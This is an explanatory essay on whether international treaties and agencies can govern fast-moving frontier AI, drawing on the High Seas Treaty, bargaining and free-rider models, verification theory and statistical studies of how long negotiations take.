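# What International Institutions Can Achieve on Fast-Moving Technologies Such as Advanced AI

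## International institutions and the problem of speed

International institutions are the agreements and organisations through which states deal with matters that cross their borders, such as air traffic or chemical weapons. Researchers, officials and company leaders have proposed many new ones for artificial intelligence. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine such proposals. Much of the concern is with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a few companies make. States usually need years to conclude a treaty or set up an agency, while frontier systems change within months.

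The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, gives the usual reasons for international rules. Companies build a system in one country and offer it in others, the harm may occur in yet another, and strict rules in one place can push firms to a laxer one. The report also notes that common rules limit national sovereignty, leave less room for experiment, and can require long negotiations among governments that want different things. It treats whether a given problem needs international rules as an open question.

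### Treaties, agencies and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding in international law, but only on the states that consent to it. An international agency is an organisation that states create, fund and staff to carry out a task, often one set by a treaty. *International AI Institutions* uses "institution" in a helpfully broader sense that includes formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, small secretariats that serve a single treaty, and informal groups of states such as the G7. Informal groups can often move faster because they exclude most countries and their members already agree on a good deal.

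Soft law consists of declarations, standards and codes that states accept without taking on a legal duty. It is weaker than a treaty and harder to enforce, but states do follow it, and it can fill the gap when talks on a stronger agreement stall. *International AI Institutions* notes that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements in its foreign policy generally. International responses to AI so far are "overwhelmingly non-binding", the legal scholar Chesterman writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026).

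### One treaty from proposal to staff

The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters that belong to no state, is recent enough to show how the process works today. Diplomats call it the BBNJ Agreement, for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction".

A treaty starts when some governments, scientists or campaigners argue that the law has a gap. An existing body then issues a mandate, which is a decision to open formal talks on a stated subject. For the high seas treaty, these early stages took longest. The High Seas Alliance, a coalition of conservation groups, counts almost two decades of discussion, with formal negotiation taking up only the last five years, from 2018 to 2023. The pandemic interrupted the sessions. The fifth session ended without a treaty in August 2022, and delegates finished the text when they resumed in March 2023.

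States adopted the treaty on 19 June 2023, which made the text final but not yet binding. It was open for signature from September 2023 to September 2025, and 145 states signed. A state signs to show that it intends to join, then ratifies to formally consent to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. Palau ratified first, in January 2024, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*. The treaty needed sixty ratifications to enter into force, and the sixtieth came about twenty months after Palau's.

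The High Seas Treaty, also called the BBNJ Agreement, began to bind its parties on 17 January 2026, 120 days after the sixtieth ratification. It had 83 parties by that date, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) states that the treaty bound only the states that had ratified it. Germany, Canada and Australia did not ratify until September 2026, in the week that the total reached one hundred, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

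A treaty may take effect before it has any staff. A preparatory commission began work on the High Seas Treaty's institutions in April 2025, before the treaty took effect, which saved some time. The United Nations has scheduled the first Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing meeting, for January 2027. The secretariat has no seat. Xiamen, Brussels and Valparaíso were still competing to host it in November 2026, according to *China's Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

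The High Seas Treaty entered into force a little over two years after it opened for signature, which was quick by the standards of the field. According to the research institute IDDRI, recent environmental treaties have taken an average of four years, and those on the ocean about twice that. The High Seas Treaty can correctly be said to have taken either two years or twenty, depending on the starting point, so any figure for how long a treaty takes needs clear start and end points.

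The number of ratifications can also be misleading. A hundred parties is a real achievement for an ocean treaty, but for frontier AI it matters far more which states join. Nearly nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States or China, according to figures reproduced by Bengio and colleagues. Without those two countries, an AI treaty could enter into force on schedule with a hundred parties and still miss most of the models it was meant to cover.

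### Five levels of ambition

The goals proposed for international agreements on AI fall into five levels of ambition, each with a precedent in another field. We can infer little about an agreement's goal from its legal form, such as whether it is a treaty or soft law.

| Level of ambition | What states undertake | An example | What "governing" means here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | To pool findings and work from the same facts | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research | Informing decisions that states remain free to make |
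| Giving notice of incidents | To tell other states promptly when something goes wrong | The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Warning others in time to protect themselves |
| Common standards | To apply the same technical rules at home | The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules for aircraft and airports | Aligning national rules, which each state enforces itself |
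| Verification | To let outsiders check what they do | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit chemical plants | Catching breaches, or deterring them |
| Binding limits | To cap or end an activity | The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Constraining what states and companies may do |

The word "govern" can refer to any row of this table, which causes a good deal of the disagreement about AI. People who argue that international bodies cannot govern AI in time usually mean that these bodies cannot verify or limit it. That is compatible with the reply that they already govern it, which usually refers to shared reports and voluntary standards.

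An agreement's legal form also does not determine how ambitious it is. The convention on nuclear accidents is a binding treaty, but it requires its parties to do little more than report an accident promptly and informatively. States adopted it within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, which is one reason to doubt that treaties are inherently slow. A narrow treaty can be adopted quickly when a catastrophe has just convinced states that it is needed.

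Even a modest goal can take a long time to achieve. The IPCC, the model people invoke most often for AI, only assesses evidence, and its work is meant to be "never policy-prescriptive". *International AI Institutions* cites an objection from the critic Roberts that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessment came before the IPCC, while AI has had nothing comparable. The review also reports a concern that researchers on digital technology, unlike climate scientists, often cannot access the data because companies hold it. Two of the review's seven institutional models, joint international research and the distribution of benefits, fall outside the five levels here because they are ways of building or sharing AI more than of controlling it.

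### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Scholars of technology policy use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules for it. A rule may take effect late, or it may take effect on time but describe a technology that people have stopped using.

Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The technology can therefore change while lawmakers are still working on the rules. Their point is about legislation in general, and a treaty that needs new national laws adds its own stages to the process.

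Their example of a rule that ages badly is the compute threshold, which attaches duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. Regulators like such thresholds because developers can count the operations used in training, and for years more training compute did mean a more capable model. Then developers found that they could also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, a technique called inference-time scaling. A model can therefore stay under the threshold in training and gain extra ability afterwards, when the rule no longer measures its compute. Bengio and colleagues write cautiously that this "may challenge the effectiveness" of such thresholds. Distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, adds to the problem because the cheaper model gains abilities that its own training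 compute would not predict.

Negotiators can partly address the problem of speed with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later decisions or to national law. If a numerical limit is in an annex that a committee can revise, it can be updated without replacing the treaty, but states must trust the committee to revise it.

Speed is only half of the difficulty, because societies often learn of a technology's harms after it has become hard to change. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that preventing harm requires both knowing that it is coming and being able to change the technology, and that these two conditions rarely hold together. Early on, control is easy but the harms are unknown. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article,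 attributes this to the fact that a young technology is still changing shape, and its effects show only as people deploy it, scale it up and build their affairs around it. By the time the harms are plain, changing the technology is slow and expensive because it has become "part of the whole economics and social fabric", as Collingridge puts it in a passage quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018).

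The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma are different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. If diplomacy were faster, the gap in pace would narrow, but diplomats would still not know what to prohibit. Chesterman observes that states find it hard to act even on climate change, which moves slowly and on which scientists largely agree. AI, by contrast, is developing quickly, and experts disagree about it.

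Bengio and colleagues describe AI policymakers' position in terms very similar to Collingridge's and call it the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Chesterman gives an example of each error. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and governments waited two decades before seriously trying to address the harms of social media. He thinks large changes in world institutions need a crisis, and he cites the Montreal Protocol as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. If he is right, governments tend to become willing to act late in Collingridge's sequence, when a technology is hard to control.

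### How fast frontier AI is moving

One common measure of pace is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In one of the most careful international reports on AI, Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025 and gave a doubling time of about seven months. Early in 2026 an online analysis, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, reported a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, based on new data from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The international report's figure was therefore out of date by about the time it was published.

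The High Seas Treaty took about 31 months to enter into force after its adoption. In that time, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about twentyfold, and one that doubles every three and a half months grows more than four-hundredfold. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because trends can change and the measure depends on which tasks METR chooses, a weakness acknowledged in the same analysis.

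METR assessed the pace more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would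 stop further acceleration over the next year, and that the results may not carry over to messier real-world work.

If negotiators had planned on three years of progress at the older rate, the same progress would take eighteen months at twice that rate, about 28 months at 1.3 times, and twelve months at three times. Any of these would be a problem for a timetable like that of the High Seas Treaty, but 28 months and twelve months call for quite different plans.

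Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access for the assessment, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. An international inspectorate would face the same conflict between scrutiny and secrecy, and governments would also have secrets to protect.

Faster technological change also does not hurt all five levels of ambition equally. A duty to report serious incidents within days stays useful when models improve, but a standard for testing them needs regular revision, and a limit that rests on a fixed number is likely to fail soonest. Speed therefore makes some possible tasks of international institutions much more vulnerable than others, but it is not enough on its own to conclude that these institutions are useless for AI.

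### Three questions

Whether there is time for an agreement depends on the length of the window between credible evidence of a danger and the point after which an agreement comes too late. Nobody knows how long this window is for frontier AI, or whether it has already opened. States can do some of the work before it opens, as the preparatory commission for the High Seas Treaty did before the treaty took effect.

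To be realistic, a goal must be one that states would accept and that would still do some good by the time they accepted it. These requirements can conflict, because the agreements that are easiest to reach may change the least.

Any forecast of what a treaty or agency will achieve has to start from a reference class, the group of past cases that supplies a first estimate for a new one. The estimate for international action on AI is years or decades if AI resembles the high seas, but months if it resembles nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. Analysts have no agreed way to decide in advance which it resembles, so their forecasts should be tentative.

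## Theory: why states agree slowly and promise little

Ratification procedures and crowded diplomatic calendars explain some of the delay in making treaties. International relations theorists attribute much of the rest to states' incentives. They usually analyze these with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and start with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by breaking a bargain whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it than if both broke it. No court or police force can force states to keep their bargains, so a treaty lasts only if keeping it is in its parties' interests.

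### Holding out for better terms

In the standard answer to the prisoner's dilemma, states that expect to keep dealing with each other for years can protect a bargain by threatening to retaliate against cheats. The threat works better the more they care about the future. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but adds that states must first choose a deal, and there are nearly always several possible versions of it.

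His model therefore has two phases. In the first, two states bargain over two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a favourite, and each holds out at some cost until one gives way. In the second phase they carry out the deal as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Caring about the future helps them in the second phase and hurts them in the first. If a deal will last for decades, the better terms are worth having for decades, and a patient state loses little by waiting another year for them. Where the states do not settle at once, the average delay is

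(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is how much more a state gets each year from its favourite deal than from the other deal, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses without a deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. As r approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

In Fearon's example, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, gains 1 a year under the deal it prefers and gains 0 under the other, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The average delay is one year, and the states settle within the first year about 63 per cent of the time. Halving the discount rate doubles the average delay to two years and lowers the chance of settling in the first year to 39 per cent.

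The model is useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, but its formula cannot reliably predict the date of an AI treaty. The 63 per cent figure comes from the slowest of the game's equilibria (patterns of behaviour that no player gains by leaving), and others are quicker. If states can split their differences in many ways instead of choosing between two packages, bargaining theory makes no clear prediction about delay. Fearon also warns that leaders' discount rates are hard to measure even in past disputes. Researchers have since tested the model's main prediction on samples of real treaties.

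The implication for frontier AI is mostly discouraging. A government that expects today's terms to fix its military and economic rank for decades has strong reason to hold out for better ones, especially if it believes it is ahead. Fearon finds this reasoning in the early Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. The arms race was costly for both sides, but Dulles thought it worth continuing because he expected the Soviet Union to exhaust itself first.

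The same logic suggests that an interim agreement of a year or two should be easier to reach than a permanent one, because states have less reason to haggle when the gains from cooperating will be short-lived. But each renewal would reopen the bargaining, and states may fight over interim terms if they expect them to become the baseline. Having a limited time to reach agreement could also help, but only if both governments believed the limit was real. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, they let such deadlines pass more than once.

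### The temptation to stay outside

Fearon's model has two states. Having more states creates another problem, because each can benefit from the others' restraint without joining them. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, starts from the rule that no state has to join a treaty and a member can usually leave after giving notice. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members prefer to stay and outsiders don't want to join.

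A small example shows how much this requirement limits cooperation. Suppose ten states could each restrain a dangerous activity. Each state that does so loses 3.5 units and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state will act alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. Three states acting together would still have a net loss of 0.5 each. Four would have a net gain of 0.5 each, and their group would be stable. If one left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would lose its gain of 0.5.

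If a fifth member joins, each of the five gains 1.5. But each member knows that if it left, the other four would continue because they would still gain, and it would receive a benefit of 4 without restraining itself. The group therefore shrinks back to four, even though each state would gain 6.5 if all ten restrained themselves.

The result gets worse as the problem becomes more important. The table keeps the cost at 3.5 and varies only the benefit each state's restraint brings to every state.

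| Benefit to every state | Size of the stable group | Gain per member | Gain per state if all ten took part | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 20% |

When restraint brings a larger benefit, a smaller group of states can make it worthwhile for its own members, so more states can leave restraint to others. Barrett reaches the same "important yet depressing" result with a different argument. Large gains make free riding attractive, so only stiff penalties can deter it. Such penalties usually also hurt the states that impose them, and would-be free riders know this and discount the threat. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already found that such treaties improve little on no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

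It is not yet clear how general the small-group result is. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small groups came from examples with particular formulas, much like the one above. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that the group can be large and can grow over time if members cooperate only partially, which means asking less of each other.

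The most hopeful difference between frontier AI and the ten-state example is that fewer states need to agree. With only two, neither can rely on the other to carry on alone, so neither can free ride. Under the conditions in the last row of the table, two states would cooperate fully. Barrett likewise sees a "huge qualitative difference" between two-player and three-player games, because full cooperation may become impossible to sustain with three or more players once they can renegotiate. On climate, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends talks among only the twenty or so largest emitters. AI talks have a much better starting point while the United States and China remain so far ahead of everyone else, but more countries will have to take part if distillation and cheaper computing let them build dangerous systems.

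Uncertainty about the risks is a serious difficulty because the benefits in the table are what each government believes them to be. If all ten governments thought that each state's restraint was worth only 0.3, even a treaty among all ten would leave each of them worse off by 0.5, and they would have nothing to negotiate. A government that thinks the danger is speculative may therefore reject a treaty even if it has no wish to free ride.

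Fear of accidents can encourage restraint. If the benefit is 1, as in the original example, and each government also believes that restraint would spare it accidents at home worth 3, its net cost falls to 0.5. That is less than the benefit, so it will restrain itself whatever the others do. More plausibly, a government would like to slow down but fears falling behind, so it wants to do what its rivals do. This is a coordination game, which states can solve without an enforcer once they trust that the others will slow down too. Both cases depend on the danger being mainly to the developer's own country, and on its government believing that the danger is real.

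States can also change the payoffs deliberately. Suppose members restrict trade with outsiders, so that an outsider loses 0.5 for every member. When four states are in, a fifth gets 1.5 by joining and 2 by staying out, so it stays out. When six are in, a seventh gets 3.5 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it joins, and the remaining three follow. The difficulty is getting from four members to six. The ozone treaty used a threat of this kind. Barrett thinks it was credible mainly because of leakage, the tendency of production to move to countries outside an agreement, which gave members their own reasons to restrict trade with outsiders.

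AI developers might move their work in the same way, and states could threaten to withhold advanced chips from countries that took them in. I expect this threat to work better against a small country that hosts data centres than against either of the two leading states, which could retaliate and do great harm to everyone else.

### Good compliance with undemanding treaties

States comply with most of the treaties they join, which seems to contradict this pessimism. In the 1990s, a group of scholars whom their critics called the managerial school concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They argued that most breaches result from vague treaty texts or weak administrations, and that the remedy is advice, money and openness.

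Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but question whether this shows much cooperation. States tend to sign treaties that they expect to keep, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties require little. They compare this to a school board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals. She decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras have switched to easier music.

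Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the distance between what it requires and what states would have done without it. Deeper treaties create a greater temptation to cheat, so they need heavier punishments. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods if either country cheats. Even a threat never to cooperate again cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

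Their historical evidence fits this pattern fairly well. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, was far more ambitious and had far more violations. The treaties at the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they cut weapons substantially with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its old plans are a poor guide to what it would have built. The reply is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in the thesis, which measures a treaty's depth against what states would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, and analysts can revise their estimates of it after the fact.

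An AI treaty that required developers to run tests they already run would have excellent compliance but change little. When technology advances quickly, a fixed limit can also become more demanding over time. If a capability doubles every seven months, a ceiling set at twice today's level would bind nobody for the first seven months. After that, the temptation to break it or withdraw would grow, so good compliance in the first year would be weak evidence of compliance in the third.

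### Inspections that reveal too much

If states could see each other's conduct clearly, they would respond quickly to cheating and have much less reason to fear it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states are reluctant to allow inspections because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons can also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it. The first state will keep the deal if

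δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, G is the gain if it does, and k is the cost of arming. The left-hand side is the expected penalty, where S is the reward for compliance that a cheating state forfeits and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The discount factor δ reduces the value of anything that comes a period later.

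Under this condition, a technology that lets a cheat succeed sooner needs much closer monitoring. For example, take the invented values δ = 0.95, S = 2, G = 8 and k = 0.2. If secret arming has a one-in-five chance of success per period, monitors must detect at least 62 per cent of unfinished attempts. If the chance is one in four, they must detect at least 86 per cent.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the deal. If that limit is 70 per cent, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this conflict between transparency and security, some deal would always be available, however great the temptation to cheat.

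They find the conflict in Iraq's resistance to weapons inspectors, in the failure to limit armies and air forces between the wars, and in negotiations throughout the Cold War. States did limit large warships between the wars, because spies could count them without anyone's permission. The cases support the mechanism, but the researchers chose the three settings, so we can't infer from them how often it is decisive.

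By their criteria, some features of frontier AI make an agreement harder and others make it easier. AI software is hard to monitor because it is small, quickly made and similar to civilian products, and they name cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) adds that states do not want a military limit to deprive them of valuable civilian uses. Inspections are less threatening where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country. Those conditions fit American developers better than Chinese ones, and a deal between the two countries needs monitoring that both can tolerate. Private firms also have commercial secrets, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. Remote monitoring could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy, as satellites did for nuclear missiles.

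Vaynman argues in a later book that political uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can also open the way to arms control. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may adopt a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge, while those that had expected deception may risk one with intensive verification. These openings are hard to predict, which is another reason to draft agreements before states are ready to sign them.

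### When states prefer soft law

A state that finds a binding treaty too demanding can still promise something weaker. Legal commitments vary in how strongly they bind, how precise they are, and how much power they give to a court or agency. States can weaken any one of these and keep the others. For example, they can agree to a framework convention with imprecise obligations, or to a technical standard, which may be very precise without being binding.

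Hard law makes a promise more believable, because breaking it damages a state's reputation and gives others a legal claim. It also takes longer to negotiate and requires states to give up more control. Soft law makes most sense when states are unsure how a problem will develop, when the subject touches on national security, or when their interests differ widely. All three conditions hold for frontier AI, so this theory would lead us to expect the current predominance of non-binding agreements. Soft law also lets companies take part directly, which matters when they know more about the systems than governments do.

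Fearon's explanation is less charitable: he expects states to sign vague agreements for political show when they think nothing stronger could be enforced. A declaration on AI may therefore be an early step in learning or a substitute for action, and its text will rarely show which. Better evidence would be whether states later make the promises more precise, pay for staff, or accept some outside checking.

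### Delay under unanimity

Many international bodies decide by consensus, which gives every member a veto. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2020) models how this affects the pace of talks. Before each round, every party can publicly commit to reject any offer below a chosen share. Some of these commitments hold and others fail. A randomly selected party then proposes a division.

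Suppose three parties are negotiating, each commitment holds four times in five, and a deal requires at least one of the two responding parties to abandon its demand. The chance of a deal in any round is then 36 per cent, and the talks take almost three rounds on average. Miettinen and Vanberg find that under unanimity the expected delay grows with the number of parties, and that long gaps between sessions can increase the losses.

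If the rule changes to "all but one", the delay disappears from their model. A party that demands too much can now be left out of the winning coalition, so the parties compete to be included and stop making aggressive commitments. In other models, unanimity does better than majority rule. Miettinen and Vanberg cite one in which the sum to be divided changes over time. Unanimity is always efficient in that model, while a majority may rush into a poor deal because its members can shift the losses to the minority.

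The "all but one" result has limited use for AI because the model assumes that a vote binds even those who lose it, and no vote can force the United States or China into a treaty. If the others go ahead without either country, they save time but lose a party they need. Majority voting could do more good inside an agreement that both have already joined, for example to update a testing standard or a threshold in an annex. Both governments would have to accept in advance that they might lose such a vote, and they would probably bargain hard over the voting rule.

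## Statistical studies of how long agreements take

Researchers can test two of the theoretical predictions about delay against real agreements: talks should take longer when more states take part, and when states expect to live with the result for decades. For a long time, hardly anyone had the data. In *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) described systematic work on the subject as "seriously lacking" and compiled a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements from several fields, recording how long each negotiation lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal.

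Most research since then covers trade agreements. Governments have concluded hundreds of them, the texts resemble one another, and ministers usually announce when talks begin and end. Trade negotiations are therefore the best-measured kind of international negotiation, but other kinds are more similar to a negotiation over frontier AI.

### How long talks last

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, searched news archives for the start and end dates of talks on 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. The talks lasted 28 months on average. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, assembled a larger sample of 198 trade negotiations since 1990. The median negotiation took 645 days, or about 21 months, but a few very long ones raised the average to two and a half years.

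The shortest negotiation took 26 days and produced the 1998 agreement between India and Sri Lanka, while the longest, between Australia and South Korea, took almost fourteen years. With a range this wide, the average is a poor predictor of how long any single negotiation will take.

The range also depends on which agreements researchers include and when they start and stop counting. In Tarlea's *The Suspense of Trade Agreements*, the shortest negotiation took 316 days and the longest took 5,125. Moser and Rose generally count from the announcement of a joint pilot study, if the countries held one, to the political deal, which can come months before the signing. Other researchers count to the signing.

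### The number of parties

To find out what slows talks down, Moser and Rose use a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical research on survival times. Here the "hazard" is a welcome event: it is the chance that talks still under way today will produce a deal tomorrow. The model lets this chance rise or fall in any pattern as the talks grow older. It assumes only that each feature of a negotiation multiplies the chance by a fixed amount:

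h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

In this formula, h₀(t) is the baseline chance after t days, each x is a feature such as the partners' average income, and each β is that feature's weight, estimated from the data. A negative weight means that talks are slower when the feature's value is higher.

The weight on the logarithm of the number of partners is −0.642, so doubling the partners multiplies the hazard by 2 to the power −0.642, or about 0.64. On any given day, talks among four countries are 36 per cent less likely to conclude than otherwise similar talks between two, and talks among ten are 64 per cent less likely. If the hazard stayed constant over time, which it may not, talks among ten countries would take about 2.8 times as long as talks between two.

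Negotiations also take longer when the partners come from more than one world region, which halves the hazard (the rate at which ongoing talks conclude). Richer countries and those that trade more finish sooner. Whether the United States or the European Union takes part makes no clear difference.

Moser and Rose compare these results with the rounds of world trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). The first round, in 1947, took six months with 23 participants. The Kennedy Round took 37 months with 62, the Tokyo Round 74 months with 102, and the Uruguay Round 91 months with 123. The pattern is less consistent than Moser and Rose suggest. The round in 1950 and 1951 took seven months with 38 participants, while the next took 16 months with 26. The agenda also widened over the decades, so the extra participants cannot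 explain all the extra time.

The most dependable finding in this literature is that talks take longer when more parties take part. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (Mölders 2016) also finds that two-party trade talks go significantly faster. According to *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021), Canada spent 113 months negotiating with Honduras, Guatemala, Nicaragua and El Salvador as a group, then gave up and concentrated on Honduras alone. For frontier AI, this favours starting with the United States and China and admitting other states later, although even talks between those two would be slower because they are in different regions.

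### Ambition and unfamiliar commitments

Lechner and Wüthrich ask whether talks take longer when an agreement demands more than its members have accepted before. To describe each country's past agreements, they use 152 yes-or-no features, such as whether the country has opened a given service industry to foreign firms. A new agreement's "relative scope" is roughly the share of those features on which it goes beyond the members' earlier commitments.

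In the published results, each increase of 0.1 in relative scope adds about 279 days to the talks, but only when the partners are democracies. The proposed explanation is that voters cannot tell how much an unfamiliar commitment will hurt them, so leaders who answer to voters bargain for exceptions. Investment, intellectual property and services cause the most delay.

A first treaty on frontier AI would contain little that states have accepted before. Multiplying the 279 days to estimate the total time for such a treaty would be a mistake, because few agreements in the sample are close to entirely new. Still, the direction of the effect suggests that an incident-reporting duty similar to existing ones for nuclear accidents would be quicker to negotiate than a limit on training, which no state has accepted. For a deal between the United States and China, even the direction is doubtful, because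 the effect did not appear outside groups of democracies.

Revising a model of this kind can also change its results. In their 2016 draft, Lechner and Wüthrich found that differences between countries' starting positions affected whether talks began but not how long they lasted. In the published article, which used the same number of negotiations, they found that such differences did lengthen the talks.

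Mölders's results also changed between versions of the same research. The 2012 version, *On the Path to Trade Liberalization*, linked more democracy to delay, mainly during ratification, while the 2016 version links less democracy to slower negotiation. Claims about which political systems negotiate faster therefore deserve much less confidence than claims about the number of parties.

### Who makes the first proposal

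In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) looks beyond trade to 168 multilateral agreements. She tests whether negotiating time depends on the number of parties, the agreement's duration, and the involvement of international organisations and non-governmental groups. Her main finding is that when an international organisation makes the first proposal, talks on security agreements last longer, while talks on other subjects are shorter.

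The organisations may not be the main cause of this difference. Governments tend to guard security matters closely, and an organisation may make the first proposal on the very subjects where no powerful state wants to lead. Simonelli's result still gives AI diplomats a reason to consider who should draft each agreement. A United Nations body might speed up an agreement on shared testing standards but slow down one on military uses, if governments regard the first as technical and the second as a matter of security.

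### Quick agreements that expire

Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested Fearon's prediction about long-lasting deals on a random sample of agreements from different fields. Long-term agreements without an expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements that had one or were short-term for another reason.

Negotiators thus face a choice between an early agreement and a durable one. Suppose that, ignoring ratification, a two-year agreement takes 12 months to negotiate and a permanent one takes 24. If the danger arises in month 18, only the two-year agreement will be in force. If it arises in month 40, the two-year agreement will have expired unless the parties have renewed it. If each renewal has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of three successive renewals, which would keep the agreement in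 force for eight years, is about 51 per cent.

The early agreement looks better for a technology that changes within months than it does for a border. The terms would need revision after two years anyway, and the renewal gives the parties a date to revise them. The permanent agreement is more valuable if political relations are likely to get worse, because states may then be unable to agree on anything new.

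The twofold difference may not be entirely due to expiry dates, because states choose which agreements should expire and may choose the easier or less important ones. If so, adding an expiry date to a hard bargain over AI would shorten the negotiation by less than half. The finding matches a prediction the theory made in advance, which makes a real effect more likely, but the size of that effect for AI is unknown.

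### From signature to entry into force

Negotiating an agreement often takes less time than getting from signature to implementation. *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025), a chart from the investment firm Apollo, uses data on twenty American trade deals that Freund and McDaniel collected at the Peterson Institute, an economics research centre. The deals took an average of 18 months from launch to signature and 45 months from launch to implementation, so the period after signature averaged 27 months.

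Bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors, show the same problem on a larger scale. Haftel and Thompson analysed more than 2,500 of them and summarised the results in *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*, published by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Both parties ratified within two years in only half of the cases. At the end of 2007, almost a quarter of the signed treaties were not in force, although some were recent and may have needed more time. Ratification was slower where treaties had to pass difficult votes in the legislature, and faster where governments could better predict what their own political systems would accept.

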